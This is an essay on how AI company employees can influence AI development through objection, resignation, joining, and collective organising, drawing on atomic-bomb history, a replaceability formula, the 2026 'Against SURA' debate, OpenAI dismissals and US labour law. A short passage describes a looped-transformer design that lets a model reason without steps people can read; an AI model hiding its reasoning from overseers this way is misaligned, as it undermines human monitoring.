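The best-known attempt by the makers of a dangerous technology to influence its use came in June 1945. Seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American atomic bomb project, wrote a report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the group. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. They warned that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations first, in a desert or on a barren island.

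Franck took the report to Washington and left it for Stimson. In a covering note, Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project, objected that the report overlooked the lives the bomb might save. There is no good evidence that Stimson read the report. Days later, a panel of four senior scientists (Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) said they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems that the bomb raised.

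Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project and had signed the Franck Report, then organised a petition to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even if both conditions were met, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibility before deciding. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and distrusted Szilard, held it until August 1. Truman apparently never saw it, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6.

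The forecast was very good. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and the arms race followed. The recommendation was much less clearly right, because nobody knows whether a demonstration would have persuaded Japan to surrender. The Chicago scientists could speak with authority about how quickly another country could build a bomb, but much less so about the Japanese cabinet. Stimson could have accepted their forecast and still rejected their plan, but he would have had to consider both.

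The scientists' failure is weak evidence that they were wrong to try. They had evidence that few others possessed, they had consulted one another, and signing would harm them much less than the decision might harm the world. Their failure had more to do with the route they chose. Secrecy kept them from appealing to the public, so they had to make their case through people who disagreed with it. After the war they could speak openly, and many of them went to Washington to oppose a bill that they thought would give the army too much control over atomic energy. In 1946 Congress passed a different law that put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists had less success with international control, which needed the agreement of the Soviet Union as well as Congress.

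AI insiders can usually choose how to raise an objection, a choice Szilard lacked. An employee who dislikes her company's draft bill can object to the policy team, and she should probably start there. But the team may have written the draft, in which case her objection is in the hands of people it opposes, much like Szilard's petition when it reached Groves. Anthropic promised to revise its language on state law only after Politico had published the text and people outside the company had read it.

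## Leaving the company

An employee who has reported a danger and pressed for rules, without result, can still resign. She may want to stop adding to the danger, to keep her integrity by refusing work she believes is wrong, or to make people listen. One resignation can serve all three purposes, but each calls for a different kind of departure. A researcher who only wants to stop making models more capable could move to the security team instead. If she thinks the whole company is doing wrong, she may feel bound to leave even if that changes nothing. If she wants people to listen, she needs something to tell them and has to leave when they are paying attention.

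Robinson left OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic, so he clearly wanted an audience. Sharma had not expected strangers to read his farewell letter to Anthropic, and seems to have cared more about his own integrity. The usual objection to resigning is that somebody else will take over the work. This is a strong objection if the employee wants to reduce the danger, but a weak one if she thinks the work is wrong for her to do.

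### George and the weapons laboratory

The British philosopher Bernard Williams published the classic test of this objection in 1973, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. In his example, George has a new doctorate in chemistry but cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, and his wife has to support him and their small children, which strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would push the research harder.

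Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. On this view, George should obviously take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams objected that the answer could not be so obvious. He thought that each person has a special responsibility for what he himself does, rather than for what others do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he lives by. In Williams's view, it attacks George's integrity to tell him to drop that conviction whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences.

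Critics reply that George's concern for his integrity is self-indulgent and does not help the people the weapons may kill, who would rather have him in the laboratory than his rival. Williams considered this charge in a later essay on moral self-indulgence. A man who refuses such work may be admiring his own purity, but he may also be thinking only of what the gas does to people's lungs. This is a fair answer to the accusation of vanity, but it does not show that the victims would be wrong to want him to take the job.

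Williams's argument supports the claim that George may refuse better than the claim that everyone in his position must. The rival chemist, who believes in the weapons, would not betray any conviction by making them. Hubinger believes his work at Anthropic reduces the danger, so he can stay without losing his integrity, provided he is honest with himself about what the work does. On Williams's account, a capabilities researcher who privately thinks his work is indefensible, and does it because someone else would if he didn't, has a much weaker claim to integrity.

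### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 as part of a British team. He feared that Hitler would get a bomb first, and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. In a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that the Germans had apparently given up their own project. Rotblat asked to go home, and left on Christmas Eve.

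Security officers at Los Alamos had a file that accused Joseph Rotblat of planning to give secrets to the Soviets. He showed that much of it was false, and they let him leave on condition that he didn't discuss his reasons with his colleagues. He told his colleagues instead that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. The laboratory therefore lost one physicist out of a very large staff, none of his colleagues heard his argument for leaving, and the laboratory tested a bomb less than seven months later.

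Rotblat's resignation did not slow the bomb. But he had agreed to the work for a particular reason, and he stopped when that reason disappeared. Some insiders say they build AI because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. That reason could also disappear, so they should be able to name the discovery that would make them leave, such as evidence that the rival is much further behind than they thought.

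Rotblat also described why others stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and meant to argue about its use afterwards. Some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

Rotblat's influence came much later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Leaving Los Alamos probably gave him some authority at Pugwash, but it cannot have been essential, since Leo Szilard, who stayed with the bomb project to the end, also took part.

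### The replaceability argument in numbers

George and Rotblat differ in how much their absence could change, and a rough formula helps to separate the reasons. Leaving does net good if

(1 − r)h + s − v > 0

where r is the share of the person's work that a successor would do, h is the harm of that work, s is the public effect of leaving and v is the good that the person could have done by staying. The figures below are only an illustration, in arbitrary units.

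| Case | r | h | s | v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher who resigns publicly | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| The same researcher, resigning quietly | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety researcher who resigns publicly | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −2.5 |
| George, if his rival would do a fifth more | 1.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

On these figures, the capabilities researcher should leave and the safety researcher should stay. The capabilities researcher does harmful work, but a successor would do nine-tenths of it, so the harm she prevents by leaving only just makes up for the good she gives up. The whole gain from her leaving therefore comes from publicity. The safety researcher would need a public effect above 4.5 before leaving did more good than harm.

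People who accept the formula can still disagree about every number in it. An employee who thinks her company's lead makes the world safer will say h is negative, so leaving does damage even if nobody replaces her. Whether she is right depends on the company's rivals, and she may know little about them.

The value of r is also hard to estimate. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that they would be hard to replace. Most employees are easier to replace. The effect of leaving also depends on where the replacement comes from. If Anthropic hires a replacement from OpenAI, Anthropic may lose nothing while the industry as a whole slows a little. And r falls when more people leave together, because a company can quickly find one good replacement but would struggle to find fifty in a month. So even if each employee could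 justify staying because they would be replaced, the whole group may not be able to.

Insiders often forget that replaceability applies to the good they do as well as to the harm. If a successor would do half of the safety researcher's harmful work, he would presumably do some of her protective work too. If the 5 in the table is the total value of her protective work and the successor would do half of it, she gives up only 2.5 by leaving, and the result of leaving rises from −2.5 to zero. To justify staying, she has to believe that she is better at the work than her successor would be, or that nobody would replace her.

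Publicity about a resignation might persuade a senator, but it might also frighten a company into listening less to its worried staff, or make the public tired of warnings. Nobody knows in advance whether the overall effect will be good or bad, let alone how large it will be.

The formula is deliberately incomplete. It counts only consequences, so it cannot express George's objection, and it omits the pay a person loses by leaving. It also leaves open whether someone who stays is complicit in a wrong.

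### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026 this argument moved from single employees to whole companies' worth of them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, had noticed more people telling everyone who took the danger seriously to get out of AI development. He opposed them in a post on LessWrong called "Against SURA", for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the three demands that Alexander attributed to his opponents:

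- AI companies that care about alignment must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who care about alignment should quit, whether they work on capabilities or on alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its rivals.
- Countries that care about alignment should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to carry on.

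The demand that employees leave applies equally to people who test models for dangerous behaviour and people who make models more powerful, even though this is the most important distinction in the formula.

Alexander's main objection concerns what happens if the campaign fails. He divides strategies into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, everything people might do without one. He prefers Plan A but doubts that it will happen. He therefore thinks that much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on carrying out Plan C well, which requires companies full of people who understand alignment. If those people resign, the most careful companies will become less careful or fall behind, and the world will have given up its fallback for an attempt at a pause that will probably fail. He also thinks that the campaign could make a pause less likely.

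He hopes for a specific form of Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes in *Contra Scott on SURA*. In it, the companies that care about alignment widen their lead over the others. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before their rivals catch up.

The effect of mass resignation on humanity's prospects depends heavily on how likely Plan C is to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and a 95% chance of saving everyone if it does, and that Plan C has a 70% chance of working if there is no pause. The overall chance of survival is then 72.5%. If resignations raised the chance of a pause to 15% but cut Plan C's chance by a tenth, to 63%, the overall chance would fall to about 68%. If Plan C had only a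 20% chance to begin with and resignations had the same effects, cutting it to 18%, the overall chance would rise from 27.5% to about 30%.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, challenged Alexander on this point. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C a more than 90% chance of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he put the overall chance of doom at 25%, and that because a really good Plan C was a much better world than he expected, the chance of doom there was probably a little less than half as high. His estimate for Plan C is therefore an intuitive adjustment to another intuitive estimate. It also applies to a better version of the plan than he expects, whereas an employee deciding whether to resign has to consider the version she is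 likely to get.

Mowshowitz accepts that the world should prepare for a pause to fail, but he doubts that one more resignation hurts those preparations. He thinks alarming the public and teaching companies about alignment each help both plans, though to different degrees. Mass resignation could damage Plan C if everyone carried it out in full, but hardly anyone proposes that, and he denies Alexander's claim that a consensus in favour of it had formed among people who worry about AI. This is a strong reply to Alexander's claim about resigning in general, because an individual employee decides only whether she leaves, not whether every careful person in the industry does.

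Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds. He writes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. Alexander had compared such people to the many critics of AI who use frontier models themselves. Mowshowitz was appalled, because paying for a chatbot adds a tiny amount to a company's income, while a researcher builds the dangerous thing directly. He regards the comparison as a version of the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. But he allows that a person might sometimes have to do something slightly evil because the alternative is worse, as long as she doesn't pretend it is good.

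Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and counts Alexander among his heroes, complains that Plan C amounts to racing. He draws on a principle from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Almost every company thinks it is one of the good ones, so if every company that thinks this speeds up to stay ahead of the bad ones, almost all of them will speed up.

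Alexander answered that his first choice was still a pause that everyone agreed to, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. But he argued that if you try for a bargain and fail, you should not press the better side to surrender. Ben Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's examples in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander says that war is evil, but that nobody should ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He also says that American party politics is dishonest, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask honest citizens to stop voting for them.

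Pace offers different comparisons. In one, a drug cartel in Mexico is arming itself to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy later. The government would not reward the citizens. In his last example, a company that worked on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its competitor is building one and it considers its own people more upstanding. He asks whether an employee should stay.

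Which analogy fits better depends on how much safer a careful company would be than a careless one. Ukraine's army does not threaten to kill everyone on Earth if it wins, whereas the careful AI companies might, by their own staff's estimates. If superintelligence had a 40% chance of killing everyone when built by a careless company and a 5% chance when built by a careful one, helping the careful company win would look a lot like defending Ukraine. If the figures were 85% and 80%, it would look like Pace's doomsday device. The comparison with an army also leaves out that a careful company's progress can make its rivals hurry. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for someone doing safety research, who can improve the odds without speeding up development much, and weakest for someone training the next model.

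Geoffrey Irving (2026) made a different complaint in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, that Alexander had chosen the weakest version of his opponents' plan for companies. A company that paused could move its researchers to alignment work instead of losing them, and resume training if no other company paused. An employee could then move to alignment work rather than leave or carry on as before, but only her managers can offer her that option.

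### Carlsmith's case for joining

Some people worried about these risks have instead joined AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, where he wrote reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them. He still thought that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined because he expected his own work there to do more good than harm.

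His position is more consistent than it may sound. A doctor can take a job in a badly run prison without approving of the prison, if her work will make the prisoners healthier. In the formula, h is small because Carlsmith has little reason to think that his work on Claude's character makes models much more powerful. Few philosophers have studied the problem for as long as he has, so a replacement might do much less good.

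But joining also affects how outsiders see the company. If they take a resignation as a sign that something is wrong, they may be reassured when someone known for worrying about AI risk joins, whatever he writes about the risk. Carlsmith's frankness reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because more people will hear that he joined than will read his reasons. A capabilities researcher also cannot use his argument, because it depends on the kind of work Carlsmith went to do.

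### Whether insiders' judgement drifts

Every argument for staying relies on the insider's own estimate of how much good she does, which she makes while the company pays her. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that AI companies select strongly against research that does not serve the goal of superintelligence, and that financial incentives push people to play down the long-term consequences. Many Anthropic employees own shares, and Nolan reported in September that the company's stock-market listing could value it at close to $2 trillion.

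Experiments outside AI make this worry plausible. In a 1995 study by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students read the papers from a real lawsuit over a traffic accident and tried to negotiate a settlement. Some learned which side they were on before reading the papers, and others only afterwards. Among the pairs who knew their sides first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others, apparently because the students who knew their side read the evidence in its favour. These students had been in their roles for only minutes and had little at stake, whereas an AI researcher may have spent years in her role among friends who have made the same choice.

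It is less clear which way AI insiders' judgement drifts. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a machine-learning researcher outside the frontier companies, says that many of their staff are out of touch and work with "a religious energy", which he thinks leads them to exaggerate the danger. They were right early about how fast AI would improve, and he thinks they have become too confident that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. He considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. If he is right, working at a frontier company may make a researcher more frightened than the evidence justifies.

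Samuel Marks's reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation also fits badly with the idea that money mainly leads employees to ignore the danger. At Anthropic, he wrote, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior staff have probably been there longest and own the most shares, so by that reasoning they should be the least concerned.

Pay may instead affect what insiders think the danger justifies. A researcher can keep believing that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone while growing more confident that she helps by staying at the company. Believing that she helps is more convenient than denying the risk, and harder to check, because no benchmark measures how much worse the company would be without her. Coxon's description of Anthropic fits this pattern. He thought its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no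 rival would act as responsibly.

None of this shows that a particular insider is wrong, and people who leave have biases of their own. Someone who has just given up a large salary has a strong motive to believe that the sacrifice was necessary. An insider can partly guard against her own bias by writing down what would make her resign, before her shares are worth much, and giving the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI. If one of those things happens and she finds a reason to stay anyway, the friend can ask her what changed.

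### What resignations have achieved

The clearest result so far came from a narrow complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo revealed that OpenAI had departing staff promise never to criticize the company, which soon led OpenAI to release most former staff from that promise. He had a document, the public could understand what was wrong with it, and OpenAI could fix it in a few days at little expense.

Resignations over the whole direction of an industry have had less certain effects. In February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, left General Electric's nuclear division together because they thought nuclear power was unsafe. They testified to Congress and campaigned for a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear plants. Voters rejected it by about two to one that June. But days before the vote, the state adopted a milder law that barred new plants until the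 federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, and California has not permitted a new plant since. The engineers may have helped to pass that law, but the campaign had begun before they resigned, and nobody knows how much they contributed.

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is similarly difficult to judge. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving because the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that neither was acting responsibly. In *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed. The center campaigns on the subject and has reason to welcome such a surge, but Lambert, who thinks the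 fear of extinction is misplaced, agrees that the discussion spread further than even experienced commentators would have predicted.

Lambert attributes much of this to timing. People had been giving similar warnings for years without reaching many outsiders. By September, the attack on Hugging Face and an OpenAI model's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, had made the public more willing to listen. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere and that this was ordinary media work, not a political plot. Within a week, the heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, which kept the subject in the news.

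Polls cannot separate these causes. The Reuters/Ipsos survey that September found widespread worry about AI companies, but a single survey cannot show what changed people's minds. To measure Coxon's effect, a pollster would have had to ask similar people the same question shortly before and after his post. Even then, the Rogan interview and the chief executives' statements would have affected the second set of answers.

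The evidence from Washington is a little better. Gold reported that the resignation itself had alarmed some members of Congress, though no law had resulted by the end of November.

Other employees should be careful about taking Coxon as a model. Lambert doubts that anyone, including Coxon, knew how far the post would spread. The formula should use the value of s that a person could reasonably expect before resigning, and most resignations attract far less notice. The next researcher to leave with the same warning will also be less newsworthy. She should expect hostility too, since some of Coxon's critics searched his account's metadata and his personal life for reasons to dismiss him. In November, as Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, Coxon pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. That makes it harder to accuse him of profiting from the company he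 had criticised, though few of his former colleagues could give up as much without feeling the loss.

Resignations can also put direct pressure on companies. Wiblin argues that managers fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit the people the company needs. If so, a resignation matters most when it makes colleagues consider leaving too, and the company has reason to respond before they do.

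Coxon's resignation prompted Hubinger and Marks to confirm, in reply to his post, that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. The admission carried so much weight because Hubinger had stayed at the company and leads its alignment research. A company can call a former employee who says this disgruntled, but it is much harder to say that about the person leading its alignment research.

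## Staying to press for change, alone or together

Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but so do many people who have said nothing. Employees can easily believe that they do more good from inside a company, so those who believe it should be able to point to something they have done with their position.

Listing in advance what would make her leave is a start, but it commits her to nothing until one of those things happens. In the meantime she can object in writing. Roger Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings did not stop the Challenger launch, but he wrote it six months before the disaster, so nobody could claim he invented his doubts afterward. She can also refuse a particular task. In 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud division declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and a senior executive postponed the feature.

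The best evidence that a developer does good by staying is a change she helped bring about. If she has objected for three years and nothing has changed, she should lower her estimate of how much good she is doing.

By this standard, three safety researchers at OpenAI had a good case for staying in the summer of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, reports that Mikita Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. It also reports that Tomek Korbak pushed for METR, the outside evaluator, to get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing development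 so that safety work can catch up. METR published its report, and within weeks chief executives were using Wang's term, but OpenAI fired all three researchers on October 1.

### One objector and many

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo suggested to Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more resources into safeguards. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but very little changed (Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*). Altman risked little by not doing more, since one unhappy employee can usually do no more than leave.

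Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and so did many colleagues. Of about 30 people working there on the safety of human-level or superhuman AI, around 16 remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". If 14 safety researchers had threatened to resign on the same day unless the company met a shared list of demands, its managers would have had to respond, whereas they could handle separate departures one at a time.

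OpenAI's staff had already seen that they could influence the company by acting together. Transformer reported that after the board fired Altman in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. He was back within five days. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but that power would have been of little use if the researchers had all left.

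People who might act together also need to know how many others share their view. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how groups start to act. Suppose ten researchers privately think that a training run is too dangerous. One will refuse to work on it whatever the others do, another will refuse if one person already has, a third if two have, and so on, until all ten have refused. But if the boldest researcher has already quietly resigned, the other nine keep working, and each may take the others' silence for approval.

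A public resignation can prompt employees who stay to speak openly. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, one employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times. Employees at several companies who had shared such views only in private chats then began to state them publicly.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In 2026, more than 1,300 employees signed a letter warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results (Pacing the Frontier, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. The letter also showed staff how many of their colleagues were worried. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

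They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised this as clever drafting because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act.

Soon after the launch, Mowshowitz used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that about 4% of staff at the main companies had signed, and 1.9% at Google. Wang later guessed 8 to 10%. Much of the gap arises because Mowshowitz put the workforce at about 26,000, while Wang's guess implies 14,000 to 17,000. On either estimate, most employees did not sign, though a far larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names.

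The companies were comfortable with the letter. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's response that AI development may at some point speed up so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Anthropic told CNN that it was glad to see broad agreement, while Meta declined to comment (Hadas Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely" (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

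The letter is therefore poor evidence that staff will stand up to their employers. Its demand was directed at Washington, and it required nothing of the companies. It may still have helped employees who wanted more, because it is easier to ask for a pause when the company's chief scientist has signed a statement that the world may need one. After Coxon resigned, some of these employees urged top executives to pause development, and Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

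### Staff organisations

Two days after Coxon's resignation, Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project to get stronger safeguards. In a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who had argued against mass resignation, wrote that the coalition was already supporting employees who wanted to organise. He suggested they borrow the labour movement's methods without forming a conventional union.

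Alexander argues that top AI researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce. A company can replace striking baristas, but if a dozen top AI researchers threaten to walk out, it will want to negotiate even if the law doesn't require it to. The researchers would not need an election or official recognition. Two employees acting together already have some legal protection, he writes, and if "union" sounds too hostile, they can call themselves a research council.

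Such a group could set a date by which the company must let in the outside evaluators it promised in September, and could ask how much computing power goes to safety research. Alexander also thinks it would help well-meaning executives. If a chief executive promises to stop training when a model fails a certain test, rivals and regulators have little reason to believe him, because nobody inside the company can make him stop. They have more reason if his researchers have said they will strike if he breaks the promise. This is the most persuasive part of the proposal, because the staff would come close to being a forum in Bovens's sense, able to question the company and impose a consequence.

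Alexander also wants groups at different companies to make agreements. His example is the looped transformer, a design in which a model runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can reason for longer without writing down steps that people can read. Suppose Altman orders his researchers to build one because Anthropic will otherwise do so first. They could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company tried. If both groups would strike, neither company would need to fear that the other would build one first. Alexander concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build one, but governments would have a working agreement to start from.

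### What American labour law protects

Federal law protects employees who protest together about their working conditions "with or without a union" (*Elon Musk's SpaceX illegally fired workers who criticized him, NLRB alleges*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). In 1962 the Supreme Court held that a Baltimore employer had broken this law by firing seven non-union machine-shop workers who had walked out because the shop was bitterly cold. Alexander is right that a small, informal group can qualify for this protection.

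He admits that a strike over a purely political demand loses this protection, and he doubts that a court would accept the argument that the end of the world would worsen working conditions at AI companies. But he points out that many safety demands, such as protection for whistleblowers or the staffing of safety teams, also concern the workplace. Recursive self-improvement would automate the researchers' own jobs, which might also concern colleagues who do not worry about extinction.

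| What employees do | Their likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Two researchers ask for clear rules on when staff can be disciplined for talking to outside evaluators | Probably protected |
| A team strikes over plans to automate its own jobs | Probably protected from dismissal, but the company can hire permanent replacements |
| A team strikes to stop a model design that it considers dangerous to the public | Probably unprotected |
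| A union at one company strikes to support strikers at another | Often illegal |
| Staff groups and executives at two companies agree to hold back a product | Exposed to antitrust law |

Alexander does not mention that the law excludes supervisors and managers. A senior researcher with real authority to hire or discipline people could lose her job for joining, though she may have the most influence. Google DeepMind's staff in London would have to rely on British law instead.

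The antitrust problem is also more serious than Alexander suggests. Unions are exempt from antitrust law, but the Supreme Court said in 1941 that the exemption applies as long as they act in their own interest and do not combine with non-labour groups, which include employers. Alexander accepts that his looped-transformer deal may "straddle the border of legality", especially if it looks like a disguised bargain between two chief executives. He would welcome such cases anyway, because he expects weak penalties and thinks the lawsuits might still be going when human-level AI arrives. Employees should be more cautious, because a judge can block an agreement long before a trial, and people harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times their losses.

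Even clear legal protection can come too late. In June 2022 SpaceX fired several employees who had helped write an open letter criticising Elon Musk. HuffPost's *SpaceX Illegally Fired 8 Workers Who Criticized Elon Musk* reports the workers' claim that managers questioning staff about the letter showed them screenshots of private Signal chats. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, did not file a complaint until January 2024. The board can order a company to reinstate people and give them back pay, but generally cannot punish it further. SpaceX then challenged the board's constitutionality, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court kept the case on hold. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years cannot rely on a remedy that slow. Alexander agrees that being scarce would protect researchers more than the law does.

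### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang despite their scarce skills. On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Security staff looking for the source called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

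Balesni, Korbak and Wang say they were given different reasons. OpenAI told Balesni that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. It told Korbak the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although he had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. Wang was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI later said that the access itself was not the problem. All three, along with Greenblatt, deny leaking anything.

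OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three published. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they denied that the company has ever fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. It did not say publicly what the further breach was.

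Alexander writes that the accusations "now seem to be false" and that OpenAI probably punished people close to the leak to make a point. He is too confident, since the undisclosed breach may be real and a company can have good reasons not to describe one in public. But those reasons do not explain why OpenAI never gave the three researchers a written account of what they had done. When OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak in 2024, he says it told him explicitly which action he was fired for (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). The three researchers have a strong complaint about how OpenAI treated them, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether it had grounds to fire them.

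Whatever the company's motive, its remaining staff saw it remove three of their most outspoken colleagues. In Granovetter's model, such people's example leads others to act. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Some evidence points the other way. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly endorsed the core of David Robinson's criticism within days of the dismissals. OpenAI also later announced a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside, though METR said the company had redacted some of the findings. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end such work, and so far it has not.

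A conventional union might have helped them. Most union contracts require a good reason for firing someone and let the worker take the dispute to an arbitrator, who can examine evidence the company keeps confidential. One of Alexander's informal groups would have no contract, so it would first have to win the right to arbitration by threatening to stop work.

Labour law might not have helped the three much either. Their campaign was mainly about the design of models, and even an employee whose organising is protected can lose her job for a genuine breach of confidentiality. But their letter also asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, a demand their former colleagues could take up as a workplace issue. Wang told those colleagues to "take a stand now", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

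### Google and Project Maven

The best-known staff campaign against an AI project took place at Google in 2018. The company had a Pentagon contract, part of Project Maven, to help analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Within two months of the letter reaching the press, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons.

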